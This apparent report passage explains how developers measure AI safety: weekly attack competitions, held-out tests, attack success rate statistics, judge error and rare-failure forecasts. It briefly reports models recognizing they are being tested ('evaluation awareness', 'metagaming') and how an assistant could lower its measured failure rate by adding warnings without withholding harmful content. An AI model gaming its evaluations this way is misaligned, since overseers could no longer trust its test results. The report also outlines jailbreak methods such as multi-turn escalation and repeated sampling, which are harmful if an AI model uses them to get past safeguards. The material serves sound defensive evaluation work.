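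HaloGuard's developers describe a weekly cycle that uses attacks first as tests and then as training data. For four days, anyone who joins the competition can attack an assistant protected by the current classifier. The organizers pay for attacks according to their quality and novelty, and a filter removes near-duplicates. In the remaining three days, the team selects the successful attacks and retrains the classifier on them. The next week's attackers face the new version. Some attacks aim to extract secrets that the organizers planted in the system. The software scores these by checking for the exact text, so a convincing password invented by the assistant doesn't count.

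This cycle keeps producing attacks that the classifier hasn't trained on, but its weekly scores are hard to compare. A lower attack success rate could mean that the classifier is stronger or that the best attackers didn't take part that week. When the team released the first version, it had not run the competition long enough to publish a trend and left that for future work. The design is sensible, but there is not yet public evidence that the classifier improves from week to week. A developer could get clearer evidence by also testing older versions against each week's new attacks.

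Splitting a list of attacks at random doesn't adequately separate training data from test data. The same harmful request may appear in a dozen disguises and several languages, and training a model on some of these versions also prepares it for the others. The HaloGuard team therefore groups each request with its disguises, translations and harmless counterpart, and software assigns the whole group to either training or testing. This keeps closely related prompts on the same side of the split, although all the groups still come from the same writing process and may share its patterns.

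Information about a test can also leak into training when none of its items are in the training data. The HaloGuard team measured its first classifier on PolyGuardPrompts, a public multilingual test, after every major round of training, and used the results to adjust the mix of training examples. For the second version's multilingual model, the team also generated corrective training data from failures on that test. The model's score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, rose from 64.9 to 83.1 out of 100, five points ahead of the best rival. Lenin and colleagues report that the main training data shared none of the test's conversations. But because the corrective data targeted weaknesses the test had exposed, some of the lead may come from preparing for that test.

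They took more care with another test of the new version, setting aside 332 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same request, before creating any corrective data. The uncorrected classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it mostly judged the request and ignored the answer. The team warns that the test favors models trained on the later training data, because the same process produced both the pairs and that data.

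Google's main remedy is to have a group outside the development team run the tests that inform release decisions. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on the first Gemini models, calls these tests assurance evaluations and distinguishes them from development evaluations, which engineers use to improve a model. This group runs the assurance evaluations with strictly held-out data, usually at the end of a training run or at another milestone. The Gemini 2.5 report describes the same separation. The developers receive only high-level findings, and the results go to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review.

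Under this separation, engineers never see the failed prompts, so they cannot fix those particular failures. They may learn that the model is weak on fraud, for instance, and have to find their own examples. This is also why the method works, since they have to fix the general problem to improve the score. Google's practice of testing at milestones helps too. If a developer ran the held-out set every night and kept whichever version scored best, it would gradually select versions that do well on that set, even though nobody had trained on it.

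Held-out attacks also become outdated as attackers find new methods and products gain new features. Google updates its assurance tests for this reason, and acknowledges that the changes make strict comparisons between model families difficult. China's standard creates the same problem by requiring providers to update their question banks every month. A developer can limit the problem by replacing part of the set at a time and running the old and new material on the same version of the product. If the assistant fails 2% of the old requests and 4% of the new ones on the same night, the developer can tell that the higher failure rate comes from harder requests rather than a decline in safety.

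An attack can then serve each purpose in turn. Testers first use it in the held-out set to measure how the model handles an attack it was not trained on. When they retire it from that set, engineers can train on it, and after that it belongs in the regression set.

### Tools and the public record

Developers do not have to build all this software themselves. Four widely used open-source tools cover different parts of the work.

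| Tool | Owner | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model with a large library of known attacks |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Helps red teamers write and automate attacks, including ones that take several messages |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, which announced the purchase in March 2026 | Generates attacks on a particular application and runs them in its build pipeline |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Runs and records evaluations, including tests of agents that use tools |

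Promptfoo suits checks on every change, and garak suits the broad nightly scan. PyRIT is more useful to experts who want to automate their own ideas. A developer can keep both capability tests and attacks in Inspect, which makes it easier to run the same evaluation on each version. With any of these tools, the developer still has to decide which goals matter and how many failures are acceptable. A developer who uses only the attacks that come with the tools is testing with material every other developer can see.

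Frontier developers have published very little about nightly testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* comes closest. It states that automated and human evaluations ran continuously during and after training, but does not describe a nightly schedule or a score that automatically stops a version. The Gemini 2.5 report explains how automated red teaming worked and how fast it produced examples, but not how often Google ran it or what result would have blocked a release. xAI's model cards give scores for individual models.

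The detailed public accounts of repeated testing come from outside the frontier developers. Maiorano's gate ran on every change, but it protected a marketing assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model the assistant's company did not train. Astroware AI, which makes safety classifiers, runs a weekly cycle. Tool makers explain how to add attacks to an automated pipeline, which shows that the practice is feasible but not that any particular frontier developer follows it. Large developers may well run strict gates every night, but outsiders have to take their word for it until they publish the schedule, the tests and the rule for stopping a version.

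## Turning attacks into a success rate

The hypothetical assistant gives harmful help on 10 of its 500 test requests, but a release decision depends on how it will handle the requests that attackers send later. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate, just as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate of how future patients will fare. They call the quantity being estimated the attack success probability. This probability has a definite value only after the developer settles four things.

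| What the developer settles | In the assistant's nightly test |
|---|---|
| The distribution of harmful goals | Equal shares from ten categories, such as fraud and weapons |
| The success criteria | Harmful help, as the developer's written policy defines it |
| The conditions of attack | A user with no special access sends one message, with all the filters on |
| The rule for combining attempts | One try at each request |

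### The formal definition

Let P be a harmful request drawn from the distribution of goals, and L(P) the system's response to it. The success criteria, s, assign 1 to a harmful response and 0 to any other. With one try per request, the attack success probability is

α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ]

Nobody can compute α directly, because the possible requests are endless and s stands for the verdict that experts would reach if they carefully applied the developer's policy to every response. The developer instead takes a sample of n requests and uses a judge, J, in place of s:

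ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ), Pᵢ)

For the assistant, n is 500 and the judge returned the value 1 ten times, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. The ASR can differ from α if the sample is unrepresentative, if the judge makes errors, or by chance.

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work, and researchers have several ways of deciding when a goal has been achieved. Suppose testers try three disguises on each of ten harmful requests. The first disguise works on three requests, the second on two others, and the third on one more. Picking a disguise at random for each request gives an expected success rate of 20%. The best single disguise has a rate of 30%, and at least one disguise works on 60% of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" for both of the last two measures.

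The 30% may also overstate how often the attack works. If the testers chose the best disguise by its results on these ten requests, it will probably do worse on ten new ones.

### When two rates can be compared

A developer can meaningfully compare two rates if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack it, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each rate is a sound measure of its underlying probability.

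Success rates for different categories of request often can't be meaningfully compared. If the assistant fails on 6% of the fraud requests and 2% of the weapons requests, its developer can't conclude that the fraud safeguards are weaker, because nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores from a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would be sound if both sets were samples of the harmful requests that real users send, because the rates would then measure how often the product fails in each area. The developer can also compare the fraud score with the previous version's score on the same requests.

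An attack success rate is less valid when the test includes harmless requests that are labeled harmful. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests that were supposed to violate companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. With jailbreaks, the requests about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. They found that complying would clearly have violated the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something prohibited, so a model could fail by describing its abilities.

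A comparison of two systems on the same test can still be invalid, because one of them may have trained on it. The tests also do not always have to be identical. A developer checking an assistant for Canada would need different requests in English and French, but should apply the same definition of harm to both.

### What the attempt budget does

Suppose that each try at a request has a 1% chance of success, and that the tries are independent. The chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. In general, a request with success probability p on each try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability

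1 − (1 − p)^K

This formula applies to one request, but p varies across the requests in a test set, since a model may never help with some and often help with others. The success rate for the whole set is the average of the formula over all the requests, which can't be calculated from the average of p alone. The table gives results for three imaginary models, each tested on 500 requests and each with an average success rate of 1% on a single try.

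| Tries per request | Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 100 requests succeed 5% of the time, the rest never | 10 requests succeed 50% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 20.0% | 2.0% |

A nightly test that tries each request once could not distinguish these models. The model with ten weak points is the easiest to repair, because engineers can find those ten requests and work on them. Until they do, anyone who makes one of those requests will succeed after a try or two. A patient attacker could get almost anything from the model that fails occasionally on every request. A developer can't use a formula to work out which model it has, so it has to measure how the success rate rises with the number of tries.

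Chouldechova and colleagues did this in their temperature experiment on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They collected 49 responses to each harmful request under each of 49 combinations of settings. On the larger of the two chat models, single tries succeeded about 20% of the time at most temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests that had practically never succeeded did so often enough that at least one success in 49 tries became likely.

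They ran the experiment to examine a claim by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on the larger chat model and 31% for an established rival. For their own attack, Huang's team generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to select the most promising one. For the rival, they generated only one response per request. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

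In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model without disguising them, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu's team, which also counted a request as a success if any of about 50 tries worked, had reported 88% for the most successful of its 17 jailbreak methods on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the figures can't be ranked precisely. Llama 2 is also several generations old, and repetition alone may work much less well on a current model. But any developer can run the same check by sending the plain request as many times as the elaborate attack gets to try. If the elaborate attack does no better, its high score comes from the number of tries.

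### Choosing a budget

A realistic budget depends on who is attacking and what stops them. Someone typing by hand may give up after ten tries, while a program can make thousands unless the developer suspends the account. If the developer suspends accounts after 20 flagged requests, an attacker with one account has a budget of 20, and an attacker who can open 50 accounts has a budget of 1,000.

In prompt injection, the attacker can try once on each of many victims, so the one-try success rate matters more than the chance of eventually succeeding against a particular person. If someone sends the same malicious email to 100,000 users of an assistant, a one-try success rate of 1% means about 1,000 successful attacks.

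A developer who stores every response does not need a separate test for each budget. Suppose the model gave 50 responses to a request and two of them were harmful. Someone who picked ten of those responses at random would have a 36% chance of picking at least one of the harmful ones, and this is an estimate of the success rate for a budget of ten. With n stored responses, c of them harmful, the estimate for k tries is

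1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The developer averages the result over all the requests and repeats the calculation for each k up to n.

The estimates stop at n because n tries can be too few to reveal a request that rarely succeeds. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 60% chance of producing no harmful response in 50 tries. A developer who concluded from those 50 failures that the request never succeeds would predict no successes in 200 tries, but the chance of at least one is 87%.

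Repeating the same prompt also leaves out what attackers learn from a refusal. An attacker who rewords the prompt after each failure should usually do at least as well as one who resends it, so the measured curve is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Published rates often omit these details. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code. Such rates usually can't be made comparable afterwards unless the testers kept a detailed record of each attempt.

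### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag safe ones. If it makes each mistake at a constant rate, the attack success rate it reports will on average be

reported rate = (catch rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α))

The catch rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it flags. Suppose the assistant's judge has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. To find the true rate behind its reported 2%, the developer can rearrange the formula:

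α = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.013

The true rate is about 1.3%, or roughly six harmful responses in 500. The judge flagged five of these, missed one, and wrongly flagged five safe responses. Half its flags were wrong even though it accepted 99% of safe responses, because safe responses outnumber harmful ones by nearly 80 to 1.

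This judge overstates rates below about 4.8% and understates rates above it. A true rate of 3.5% would appear as 3.8%, and the assistant's 3% limit would block the release. If the same judge raised no false alarms, the version would pass. A developer who knows only that the judge misses a fifth of failures can't tell whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

Comparing a new version with the old one removes this problem only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both. Suppose engineers train the assistant to explain its refusals and suggest safe alternatives, and the judge mistakes some of these longer answers for harmful help. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, the reported rate rises from 2% to 3%, even though the assistant does harm just as often as before. In a gate that compares versions, the new training would wrongly appear to have made the assistant less safe.

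Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can report different failure rates when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. It catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

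They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored the responses in two ways. Under a judge that followed fixed rules, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Haiku and 40% against Sonnet. With a language model as judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

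False alarms become far more damaging as the attempt budget grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of a perfectly safe model's responses, independently each time, then with 200 tries per request it will flag at least one response for 87% of the requests, making the model look extremely weak. Real mistakes are less independent than this, since a judge tends to repeat its errors on the same kind of response. Even so, a person should confirm at least one harmful response for each request that counts as a success. Huang's method also limits the problem, because the scoring model selects one response and the judge rules only on that. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this procedure gave only a modestly lower success rate than letting the judge see every response.

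### How closely model judges match experts

To correct a reported rate, the developer needs the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, so experts have to mark some of the same responses. They can check all ten flagged responses in a few minutes. Measuring what the judge missed is harder, because the 490 responses it accepted probably include only one or two harmful ones, and a random sample of 50 will probably contain none. The developer can add harmful responses from a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, but these need to include borderline cases, because blatant ones alone would make the judge look better than it is.

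Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that on TASTE, a test Anthropic introduced in August 2026, a model agreed with experienced human researchers in 60% of cases. The model was judging proposals for AI safety research, where experts may themselves disagree about what is promising. Deciding whether an answer contains usable instructions for fraud is a narrower task, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often a model judge would agree with humans on it.

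*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to monitor real conversations. After each response, software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

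Those figures resemble the catch and false-alarm rates of the assistant's hypothetical judge, but they were measured against another model, a stronger classifier. If that classifier overlooks some kind of misuse, the system's failure to catch it doesn't lower the 78%. The system also flags harmful requests that Claude refused, so its flags can't be counted as successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that it is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't establish how accurately the same method would score a release test.

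The most relevant comparison is still that of Wan and colleagues, whose eight automated judges disagreed widely with one another and with a human reader. Anthropic has named some likely causes of such gaps. According to Business Standard, the company warns that model judges may favor longer responses or those from their own developer's models, and may accept a response because it carries a warning, even though it also contains the harmful information. An assistant that learned to add warnings could then lower its reported attack success rate without withholding anything.

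### Single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, taking into account how severe the harm would be. An attack success rate covers only people who ask for something harmful, while this definition also includes people who mean no harm but could be hurt by a bad answer, such as someone asking about a drug dose.

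The paper criticizes using refusal rates to measure safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on such a test but would give someone in crisis no support and no direction to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as calling that refusal "itself, a failure". For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise asks researchers applying for grants to state exactly what counts as a pass and to measure both harm and over-refusal.

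These criteria are better than counting refusals, but they are harder to apply. A simple program can recognize a refusal, while deciding whether an explanation of a cyberattack gives away too much takes knowledge of the field, and judges will probably make more mistakes on such answers. To address this, Anthropic involves subject experts in writing the criteria and checks model judges against human experts.

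Anthropic also objects to single-message tests, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user plans a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but together they show that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

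Independent research supports the objection. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, an automated framework from the Swiss university EPFL that splits a harmful goal into a series of harmless-looking requests and adapts them as the conversation proceeds. The researchers tested it on 176 harmful tasks, with agents built on models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. Attacks over several messages consistently succeeded more often than single-message tests. For some models they succeeded about twice as often, so a developer who tested those agents with single messages would have seen only about half the failures.

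Longer conversations raise the success rate, just as a larger attempt budget does. If a model had a 1% chance of giving an inappropriate answer to each message, it would fail 1% of one-message tests and 9.6% of ten-message tests under Anthropic's rule. In a real escalation the chance probably rises with each message, which would widen the gap. The rate therefore means little unless the developer states the maximum conversation length. STING partly avoids this problem by measuring how quickly an attack succeeds, so researchers can compare methods without relying on one arbitrary cutoff.

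Simulated conversations also differ each time, even when the model hasn't changed. A fixed set of single messages is cheaper and easier to repeat, so it suits a quick check on every change, while the conversations fit better into the nightly run. If the assistant does better than the night before, the developer still doesn't know why. Business Standard notes that Anthropic separates tests that observe a model's behavior from tests of whether a particular change caused it. To find out whether a new filter caused the improvement, the developer would have to run the same model with and without it.

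Even a long and varied test may not resemble real use if the model recognizes it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs of recognizing a test in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its conduct, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Those signs came from the model's internal workings and were linked to choices it made, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

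It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate how often models fail in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings while they work. Models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores helped to rank the models even though they did not accurately predict how often each would fail. The study concerned conduct, not jailbreaks, but if the same holds for attack success rates, they are more reliable for choosing between two versions than for deciding whether either one falls below a 3% limit.

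## How much a passing result proves

The assistant failed ten of 500 sampled requests, so its true failure rate may be higher or lower than 2%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The usual 95% interval runs from the rate at which a test would produce ten or more failures only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which it would produce ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here, that is roughly 1% to 3.7%. The range includes the 3% limit, so this version could pass the gate with a true rate above the limit.

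### False blocks and false certification

Chance can cause a gate to make two mistakes. A false block stops a version whose true failure rate is acceptable, while false certification passes one whose rate is too high. To work out how often each happens, suppose that every request independently has a probability p of producing harmful help. The chance of exactly k failures in n requests is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

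The gate blocks the assistant at 16 or more failures. With a true rate of 2%, the chances of 16 failures, 17 failures and so on add up to 4.7%, so the gate blocks an acceptable version about one night in 20. If the nightly results are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 30 nights is

1 − (1 − 0.047)^30 ≈ 76%

About three months in four would have at least one false block. Engineers who keep looking for faults that don't exist may stop taking the gate seriously.

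Now suppose that a change to the model doubles the true failure rate to 4%. The developer should expect 20 failures, but the weakened version has a 15% chance of producing 15 or fewer and so passing one night's test.

These figures assume that the developer draws new requests every night. If it reuses the same 500 requests, the results vary less. In the extreme case, the assistant always fails on the same ten requests and never on the others, so the count is ten every night and the gate never blocks it by chance. The interval of 1% to 3.7% doesn't get narrower, though, because the uncertainty is about requests outside the set.

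### Reducing both errors

A larger sample reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 requests and the same 2% failure rate, the interval narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%, which excludes the limit. Other remedies reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

| Rule | Chance of blocking a version with a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing a version with a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 requests, block above 3% | 4.7% | 15% |
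| The same, but after a failure test 500 new requests and block only if both tests fail | 0.2% | 28% |
| 2,000 requests, block above 3% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 500 requests, pass only with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3% (at most 8 failures) | 67% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 requests, pass only with the same confidence (at most 47 failures) | 12% | Under 0.1% |

Repeating a failed test almost eliminates false blocks, but it gives a bad version a second chance to pass. Requiring 95% confidence makes a bad version less likely to pass but causes more false blocks. With 500 requests, that rule would hold back an acceptable assistant two nights in three, so it is practical only with a larger test.

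A developer who can't run 2,000 requests a night can pool the results of the last four nights. Pooling works well for a small, lasting change but takes longer to detect a sudden one. If the true rate jumps from 2% to 4% tonight, the pooled test averages one bad night with three good ones and has only about a 7% chance of blocking the version. A test of tonight's results alone would have blocked it 85% of the time. It makes sense to use both a single-night limit for sudden changes and a pooled limit for gradual ones.

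The developer has to choose the rule before seeing any results. An engineer who reruns a failed test until it passes has a 56% chance of getting a version with a 4% failure rate through the gate within five tries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that developers register their harm categories, sampling method, target rates and decision criteria before they decide on a release.

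Comparing two versions takes more data than checking one against a limit, because chance affects both results. If the assistant's failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, testing the two versions on separate sets of 500 requests would miss the change about 40% of the time, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Giving both versions the same requests helps, because neither can then do better by drawing easier ones.

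### What zero failures prove

When no attack works, the measured rate is zero but the true rate may not be. The chance of getting no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence, the developer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

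p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test of 500 requests with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. But the assistant's test includes only 50 requests about weapons, so having no failures on those shows, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate for weapons requests is below about 6%.

Kaur applies this arithmetic to public test sets. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a model with no failures on it has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. She also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would show no failures.

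| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | In 2,100 prompts | In 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | About 300,000 |

The largest of the eight test sets she examined has 2,100 prompts. That is more than enough to detect a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 would go undetected about four times in five.

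Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and she acknowledges that its statistics are elementary and that its central result dates from 1983. She assumes failure rates because developers have published few measured ones, so her calculations show how much a test could reveal about a model with a given failure rate, but not how often any real model fails.

These bounds also hold only if the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches only 80% of them, a clean result on 520 prompts bounds the true rate at 0.72% instead of 0.57%.

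### How far a clean result should change a decision

A bound doesn't tell a developer how much more likely the model is to be safe after a clean test. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model has an elevated failure rate, p₁, or it has an acceptable one, p₀, which she usually sets at half of p₁. The likelihood ratio, Λ, is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For n prompts with no failures,

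Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ close to zero is strong evidence that the model is safe.

A clean result on 520 prompts is much stronger evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Suppose a developer initially considers two failure rates equally likely. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio Λ of the higher rate to the lower is about 0.07, and the clean result reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

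Kaur reports that, at the 1% rate, a run with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one. Both results favor a rate below 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. At the 0.1% rate, a single failure counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a run with no failures.

A single confirmed failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of clean results can prove that it never would. For harms so severe that one failure blocks a release, whether the model can produce the output may be what the developer most needs to know.

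How small Λ has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Releasing the model is the better choice when

probability it is unsafe × cost of releasing an unsafe model ≤ probability it is safe × cost of a needless delay

Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and O the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The condition then becomes

Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O)

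If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, Λ must be 0.01 or less to justify release. Kaur calculates that reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, about 9,200 when it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

This rule requires a developer to state how it weighs harm against delay, which a plain 3% limit does not. But the answer also depends on the starting odds that the model is safe, which nobody can measure directly. A developer who is 90% sure that the model is safe would need only 478 clean prompts at the 1% rate instead of 915. A company eager to release could therefore nearly halve its test by being optimistic. An outside reviewer should check how the conclusion changes under less favorable odds.

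For very rare failures, no realistic number of prompts is enough. If a developer can run at most 100,000, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model has an elevated failure rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger prompt sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Why a few attack campaigns can outweigh thousands of prompts

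One way to get more evidence is to use a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose that a team of experts has a week to attack a model. They would succeed against 90% of models with weak safeguards and 10% of models with acceptable ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to give as much evidence as one failed campaign, when deciding between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Three failed campaigns would reduce the odds more than 700-fold if they were independent.

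A high success rate against weak models is not enough to make a campaign informative. If a team would succeed against 90% of weak models and 85% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign, weak to acceptable, is 10% to 15%, or 2/3. That failure is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable than a failure by a team that would also break 90% of weak models but far fewer acceptable ones.

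The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the experts send hundreds of messages. They choose each message based on the last response, so the messages aren't independent. A second trial requires another team to start without knowing what the first team learned.

These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams. To measure them, a developer would have to run the same kind of campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Developers can build the unsafe one by removing safeguards, but precise measurement is expensive. If teams broke a weakened model in nine of ten campaigns, the 95% interval for their true success rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, with a 10% success rate against acceptable models, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that the model is unsafe. The argument for expert testing is sound, but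 a developer has to measure the team's success rate to know how much its failure proves.

### Why similar prompts count for less

The calculations for fixed tests treat each prompt as an independent trial. But a model that refuses one disguised version of a request will probably refuse the others too, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

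1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose that the assistant's 500 prompts consist of 50 requests in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the effective sample size is 500/1.9, or about 263. After a clean result, the rule of three would then give a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.6%. False blocks would also become more common, at roughly one night in ten, because failures would tend to arrive in groups.

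This is an approximation. Kaur advises developers to report the exact interval for the actual number of prompts alongside one from a statistical model that accounts for the groups. To do either, they need to record which prompts are related.

Repeated responses to one prompt create the same problem. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 in 2023, it collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response it judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. She points out that nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures. The 1,640 responses can't be counted as independent tests either, because about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful.

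### Forecasting from a small test

A failure too rare for an ordinary test to detect can still happen every day in a popular product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. At one failure per million queries, an assistant that handles ten million queries a day would fail about ten times a day. The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle for models that have to be right 99.999% of the time rather than 99.9%. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from much smaller tests.

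Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that some requests come closer to succeeding than others. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, measures the probability p that each request produces the harmful behavior and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

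score of the worst request among n ≈ c + d × log n

The team estimates c and d from the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger n. A developer could use 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included smaller tests, the figure was 72%. The average error was about 50-fold, so the forecasts that missed that range must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

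Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the team could calculate without generating any responses. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. This is closer to the information needed for a release decision, although a keyword is a crude sign that a response contains useful instructions.

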